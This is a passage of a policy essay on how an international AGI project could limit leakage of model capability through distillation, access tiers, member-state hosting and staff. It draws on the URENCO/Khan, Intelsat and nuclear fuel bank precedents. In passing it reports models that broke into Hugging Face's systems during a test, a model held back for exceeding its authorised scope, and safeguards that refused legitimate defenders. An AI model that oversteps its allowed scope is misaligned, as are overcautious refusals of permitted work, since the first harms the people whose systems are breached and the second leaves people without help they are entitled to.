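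The delay is enough to prevent useful leakage if outsiders would have been no more than ten months behind without any access. If they would have been 14 months behind, access still saves them four months. The project therefore needs to estimate their unaided progress to choose how long to hold models back. DeepSeek put Chinese developers' lag at up to six months, and Saif Khan thought it could almost double without distillation. In that case, if American companies' own release delays are short enough to ignore, holding models back for about six months would cancel most of the benefit of distillation.

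A long delay also makes access less valuable to honest users. In the example, the model the project offers is four months ahead of anything outsiders can build, which gives them some reason to want it. But at the start of the project, outsiders would have today's open-weight models, and the best of these trail the frontier by about six months. If the project began with a six-month delay, it would be offering states models little better than those they could download for free. It could start with a shorter delay and lengthen it as its lead over outside models grew.

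This calculation fails if the offered model helps outsiders do their own research. Suppose a laboratory ten months behind would normally keep pace with the project, and the model makes its research 25 per cent faster. It then makes 15 months of progress each year, so the gap shrinks by three months a year and closes after about 40 months. The project's researchers would have a better assistant, which should help them stay ahead as long as they kept working. If the project paused for safety reasons, it would lose the benefit of that assistant while outsiders kept their faster pace.

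This problem is becoming more realistic. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly that meets its High threshold for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems. A project could make its public model refuse to help with AI research, as OpenAI's models refuse some hacking requests, but AI research involves much the same programming and data analysis as other work. Refusals strict enough to slow a rival laboratory would probably also frustrate many software companies.

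Pressure from members may also shrink D. A government whose hospitals or arms manufacturers wanted the newest model would ask for an exception, and others would ask for the same treatment. Under MacAskill's draft, they could not approve a release without the United States, but they could make their support on other questions depend on getting one. Each month cut from D would bring outsiders a month closer, so if D fell from six months to two, the gap would fall from ten months to six. Businesses already press for access today. When Project Glasswing began without Indian members, Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic arguing that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. By the end of June, Anthropic had extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India.

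Even without pressure, D may change suddenly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did not stay within its authorised scope reliably enough, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Customers waited longer than planned, then received a much better model in one step. If a joint project skipped a release, distillers would get a bigger improvement in their next teacher model, so the project might need to recheck the gap before each release.

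Finally, R varies by skill. Outsiders might need four months to match the project's model overall but only one month to match its programming, leaving them seven months behind in that skill. A project that wanted ten months' protection for hacking or biology would have to hold back the model for longer, or keep withholding those abilities from the public after releasing the rest.

### What people in the lower tiers lose

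Defenders can do a great deal with restricted models. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some members of Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. The members did the counting, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. One analyst at Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm says used to take a larger team several months.

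Organisations without access benefit when a member fixes a flaw in software that everyone uses, but they get no help with flaws in software they wrote themselves, such as a national tax system or a local bank's payment service. These are often the systems for which a poorer state can least afford specialists.

Vetting can exclude capable defenders for political reasons. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled some access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US export control directive (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns*, 2026). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access while early testers including the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept theirs. Two weeks later, the US government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more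 than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). A joint project would need published admission rules and an appeal process to persuade other states that it wouldn't treat them as the American system treated ENISA.

Safeguards can stop models from helping the people they are meant to protect, including victims of an attack. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but they refused, so it turned to an open-weight Chinese model, according to Forlini. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that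 some security researchers think even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

Access tiers would hurt other businesses mainly through competition. Suppose two software firms bid for the same contract. One firm's engineers need four hours to check and finish a piece of work with the newest model, while the other's need six with an older one. The firm in the lower tier must pay wages a third lower to match its rival's labour costs. Firms in poorer countries often do pay lower wages, which is one of the main ways they win foreign customers, but a tier system could take away that advantage.

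Dennis and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that AI may benefit rich countries more, or sooner, and so widen the gap between countries. Putting poorer states in a lower tier would add to that gap. A six-month delay might matter little to a school that uses a model to explain fractions, but a government responding to an epidemic might urgently need the newest model. The project could make exceptions for emergencies, provided it decided in advance who could declare one.

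Subsidies would help with only part of the problem. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to make access cheaper for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. A similar fund could pay a poor country's API bills, but it wouldn't admit the country to a higher tier or train the staff it needs to use one. Anthropic expects that checking and repairing the flaws its models find will increasingly hold defenders back, and advises organisations to assign more people to that work.

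The project could instead offer states in lower tiers results from its newest model. A health ministry, for example, would send its question and data, and the project's staff would run the model and return an answer. The ministry would benefit from the best model without being able to collect thousands of exchanges with it. But it would have to trust foreigners with its data. India's cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, has been reluctant to do that even with direct access to Mythos. It is testing the model only on small data sets because it doesn't want to expose sensitive government systems to servers it can't control, according to The Indian Express. The states with the most sensitive problems might therefore use this service least.

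## Does the access given to member states leak more than public access?

A state that helped pay for a joint project would expect more access than any public tier offers. Its ministries and firms might get larger quotas and the newest models, and its territory might host some of the project's data centres. Its scientists might work inside the project, and its government might hold part of the encrypted weights. Each of these would let a firm in that state learn more than an ordinary customer could. But there would be few members, and the project could hold their governments responsible, which it can't do with most foreign laboratories.

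### Quotas and early models

If the project allowed each member 1 million exchanges a day, a laboratory that secretly used a tenth of that could collect 36.5 million in a year, more than Anthropic attributes to Moonshot between May and July 2026. Exchanges would most likely reach a member's own firms through government contracts. If a tax office hires a software company to build an assistant on the project's model, the company handles every question and answer, and it may also train models of its own.

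Early access could also undo the protection the project gets from delaying the release of its models. In the earlier example, a six-month delay kept outsiders ten months behind. A member's firm with immediate access would be only four months behind. If it sold its saved exchanges in the first week, the buyers would also be about four months behind, as if there had been no delay.

Under MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, firms in member states could have the chips and the permission to train on answers they collected from the project's models. Members may buy frontier chips, a right that the draft doesn't list for states in good standing, and they need no approval for training runs below 10^27 FLOP.

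### Models on members' soil

MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. A server has to decrypt the weights, at least inside its chips, to answer a request. Technicians at the site, or an intelligence service with legal power over the building, could try to copy the weights while they are decrypted.

Even without taking the weights, a host that controlled the software could record hidden reasoning traces and token probabilities, which customers never see. It could then use on-policy distillation, which the project had denied to everyone else. It could also save the answers to other countries' requests, so its own accounts would show no sign of distillation.

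Saved answers are easier to smuggle out than weights. A set of 100,000 reasoning traces of 8,000 tokens each is about 3 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth the size of a leading model, so guards watching for very large transfers might miss it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. A joint project would get that help from its members, so the agencies best able to guard a data centre would belong to a state that has its own reasons to want access to the models.

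### Staff inside the project

Scientists who return home take what they have learned with them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that joint research can strengthen a partner through its results or through the knowledge shared along the way. Its example is Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998. The lab's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open models. Knowledge also flowed the other way when, in 2015, a team there introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced the field.

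Distillation makes staff movement more dangerous because a returning engineer who knows how the project trains its models still needs training data, and the models' answers can supply it. The engineer's knowledge also makes each answer more useful. A student model's gains depend heavily on which questions are asked, and someone who had seen which ones worked inside the project could skip much of the search for good ones.

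The largest group of insiders might be company employees. MacAskill would contract development out to one or more firms, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Their employees would use the newest models every day, and a contractor that also sold its own AI products would have an obvious reason to train them on the answers. The project could require contractors to keep its work separate from their own, but the draft does not.

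### Split weights and kill switches

MacAskill would encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and divide them so that decrypting them required the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine he suggests. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum copy of his note, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing as one way to do this.

This method hides a number, such as the key to the encrypted weights, in the equation of a line or curve. Suppose the key is 5 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The project picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line:

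y = 5 + 3x

The project gives the members the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two points determine the line, and the key is the value of y when x is 0, which is 5. A member with only one point can draw a line through it to any value of y at x = 0, so it learns nothing about the key. To require six members out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

A founder's share would therefore give its firms nothing to train on. A literal ninth of the weights would be riskier, since it would reveal at least part of the model's structure.

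MacAskill also wants the leaders of every founding member to have access to kill switches for the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from taking sole control. In a variant he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if it thought others were breaking the agreement. The table lists these measures alongside the ways capability could leak.

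| Leak | What would prevent it in MacAskill's design |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the stored weights | Encryption, unless six founders cooperate |
| A founder seizes the data centres | Kill switches |
| A host copies the weights from a running server | General security only |
| A host records answers, traces or probabilities | General security only |
| Staff take home methods or saved answers | General security only |
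| A member's firm trains on answers it requested | Nothing, if the run stays below 10^27 FLOP |

The design protects the weights but not the outputs. Once six founders have unlocked a model for use, every answer leaves the data centre as readable text. A kill switch could stop new answers, but it would also cut off every honest user, and the distiller would keep the answers it had saved.

### URENCO and A. Q. Khan

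States have shared dangerous technology before. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop gas centrifuges together, in a venture that became known as URENCO. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations and can also enrich it for bombs. Under the treaty, reproduced in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), each state could use the information it received only for the joint work. Information could leave the three countries only if a joint committee voted for it unanimously.

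Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a subcontractor of URENCO's Dutch partner in May 1972. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without clearance but with his employers' consent. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year he had 16 days of unsupervised access to German centrifuge designs, which the Dutch partner had asked him to translate. He left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978.

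*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, adds that Khan's employers let him take documents home to translate. It attributes this to a misunderstanding about his clearance and reports no sign in the file that he had joined intending to steal. The file gives only one government's view, but Laufer's dates are also consistent with Khan changing his mind after India's test. A joint AI project that vetted people only when it hired them would miss such a change.

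The three governments already had a rule that nationals of other countries could see confidential information only with the joint committee's express agreement, the British energy minister Norman Lamont told Parliament in December 1979 (Hansard, 1979). The Dutch never asked for that agreement in Khan's case. They did not tell the committee when he left, and reported the breach only long afterwards. The partners had agreed on minimum security standards but left each country to apply them.

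A joint project could easily repeat this mistake, since the host of each data centre would probably want to run its own security. A strict nationality rule would also exclude many of the best AI researchers, because a large share of them come from China.

The comparison is imperfect because Khan took documents he had no right to take, whereas a member's firm would receive the project's answers lawfully and misuse them later. He also needed more than two years and a network of foreign suppliers to turn drawings into working machines, but a firm that already had chips and a base model could train a student model in weeks. Khan took the designs to a country outside the venture, so his case is weak evidence of what a member might do for its own firms.

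### Intelsat's rules on technical information

Intelsat is the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, its 1964 interim agreements gave members free access to all inventions, technical data and information. For the European allies, this was one of the main benefits of joining.

The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, were more careful. They required Intelsat to secure the right to share inventions from its research contracts with members and anyone within their jurisdiction (INTELSAT, 2021). Recipients could use an invention for free with Intelsat's satellites or with ground stations that worked with them. For any other use, they had to agree fair and reasonable terms with the owner, usually the contractor that made the invention.

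A joint project could treat distillation similarly. A member's hospital might train a small model for free to work alongside the project's models, while a software company would need a licence to sell one. This would suit members that joined partly to build their own industries and leave them less reason to distil in secret.

But a company that learned how to build a satellite still had to build and launch one, which everybody could see, whereas a firm can train a student model unnoticed. Members' rival satellite systems also threatened mainly Intelsat's revenue, while a student model might help someone attack a power grid. Intelsat's agreements exempted separate satellite systems built solely for national security. A joint AI project could hardly allow the same exemption, because military laboratories might have the strongest reasons to distil its models.

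### The nuclear fuel bank

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers countries low-enriched uranium without the technology to make it. Its board approved a reserve in December 2010. The store opened in Kazakhstan in August 2017 and received its first delivery in October 2019. It was designed to hold up to 90 tonnes, about one full load for a large reactor. A country that accepts the agency's inspections can buy from the reserve if its normal supply is cut off for political reasons, so it has less need for an enrichment plant that could also make bomb material.

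Ho and colleagues cite the fuel bank as a template for distributing AI. A fuel bank and an API both let customers use a product while the supplier keeps the means of making it, but API access reveals more about how to reproduce the supplier's technology. An engineer can't learn to build a centrifuge by studying reactor fuel, whereas a model's answers are worked examples of the skill that produced them, so a country that buys enough of them can train a model with much of that skill.

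Fuel is also easier to control than a model's answers. Inspectors can weigh it, a reactor uses it up, and a buyer can't copy it. A state that already had an enrichment plant could save work by starting from the bank's uranium, much as developers who already have chips gain most from distillation. But inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the missing fuel, whereas nobody can count the copies of a saved answer. The closest AI equivalent to the fuel bank is a service that returns only finished results.

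### When a member's firm is accused

If the project suspected a Dutch or Japanese company of training on its models' answers and left the investigation to that company's government, it would be relying on the arrangement that failed in the Khan affair. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, and the Dutch government carried out the investigation itself. The British received the findings in confidence in October. Hansard (1980) records that the Dutch parliament got a report on 29 February 1980. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear energy, this version did not mention that Khan had obtained parts of the advanced 4M centrifuge. Dutch ministries did not publish the original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (1979), until December 2005.

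URENCO's treaty had a weak procedure for disputes. A dispute went first to the joint committee, where the accused state had a vote and every decision had to be unanimous. If the governments couldn't settle it, any state involved could ask for arbitration, but another could block arbitration on security grounds. A joint project's treaty should not include that veto. It could let arbitrators see secret evidence at a secure site and give the accused firm a summary of it.

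The arbitration rules also allowed three months to appoint a chairman. At the peak rate that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, a distiller would collect about 270 million exchanges in that time. The project would have to limit the suspected accounts before arguing about guilt. A panel with no members from the accused state could then inspect the project's logs and the firm's training records.

One kind of evidence would seldom be enough to show that a firm had distilled the model. For example, if the panel initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a firm did so, and then finds a pattern of requests that is 20 times as common among distillers as among honest heavy users, the odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, or a probability of about 69 per cent. The panel could then check the firm's model for a hidden mark, using a test that detects 99 per cent of distilled models and wrongly flags 3 per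 cent of others. A match would multiply the odds by 33 and raise the probability to about 99 per cent. This result holds only if the two signs are independent and the initial estimate was reasonable.

Even then, the panel would have shown what the firm did but would know little about its government's role. The Khan affair suggests that it is more practical to test whether a government followed agreed procedures. The Netherlands broke its duties by failing to ask the committee's permission or report the breach in time, and nobody had to prove what Khan copied to show this. A joint project's treaty could require members to register contractors that handle the models' answers, report suspected leaks within a few days and hand over records on request. A panel could then check whether a member met these requirements, which would be far easier than proving what its government intended.

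The penalties should follow the same division. The firm would lose access first, along with companies under the same owner. The ministry that had vouched for it might lose part of its quota, and the whole state would lose its privileges only if its government had helped or obstructed the investigation. Intelsat's agreements are a useful model for suspension. A member's telecommunications body that broke the rules had three months to fix the problem before the board could suspend its rights, and it kept all its obligations while suspended. Expelling a state could be worse than suspending it, because an expelled state might no longer feel bound by its promise not to train frontier models.

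Suspending a founder would also disrupt the project. That founder might host a data centre, and it would still hold its share of the key. If the remaining eight founders still needed six shares to unlock a model, any three of them could block it, instead of four. The project would have to encrypt the weights again with a new key and issue new shares.

### Why the strongest member might escape

Enforcement needs two-thirds of the votes under MacAskill's draft treaty, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could block any penalty against an American firm. It might also be able to punish others alone. Companies may buy some of the 23 per cent of equity set aside for later members, but they get no votes. If they bought all of it and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the vote. MacAskill's summary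 also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

American firms would also be the most capable distillers, and the project's contractors would probably be American. Forethought describes its plan as "letting the US call the shots day to day", which could include letting it decide which accounts to investigate.

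Political interests can protect a weaker state as well. According to Laufer, the United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after learning of its enrichment plant, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then made Pakistan too important for meaningful sanctions. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons.

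The other founders could ask for a rule that the accused state has no vote in its own case. Intelsat's permanent agreements went some way towards this by letting an assembly with one vote per country decide that a state which broke its obligations had left the organisation. The United States accepted those terms, along with a 40 per cent cap on its share of the weighted votes, which had started at 60.1 per cent. But it had agreed in 1964 to renegotiate, and satellites mattered less to its security than AGI might. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. American firms could distil the project's models for years before then.

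Automatic penalties might work better. Once the panel found a violation, the firm would lose access unless members with two-thirds of the votes, and two-thirds of the founders, opposed the penalty. The United States could not cancel a penalty alone, but it could still ignore one, because half the computing power would be on its territory. The other founders could respond by using their kill switches or by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment. They would have to decide whether one firm's student model justified shutting down a project that their own hospitals and ministries relied on.
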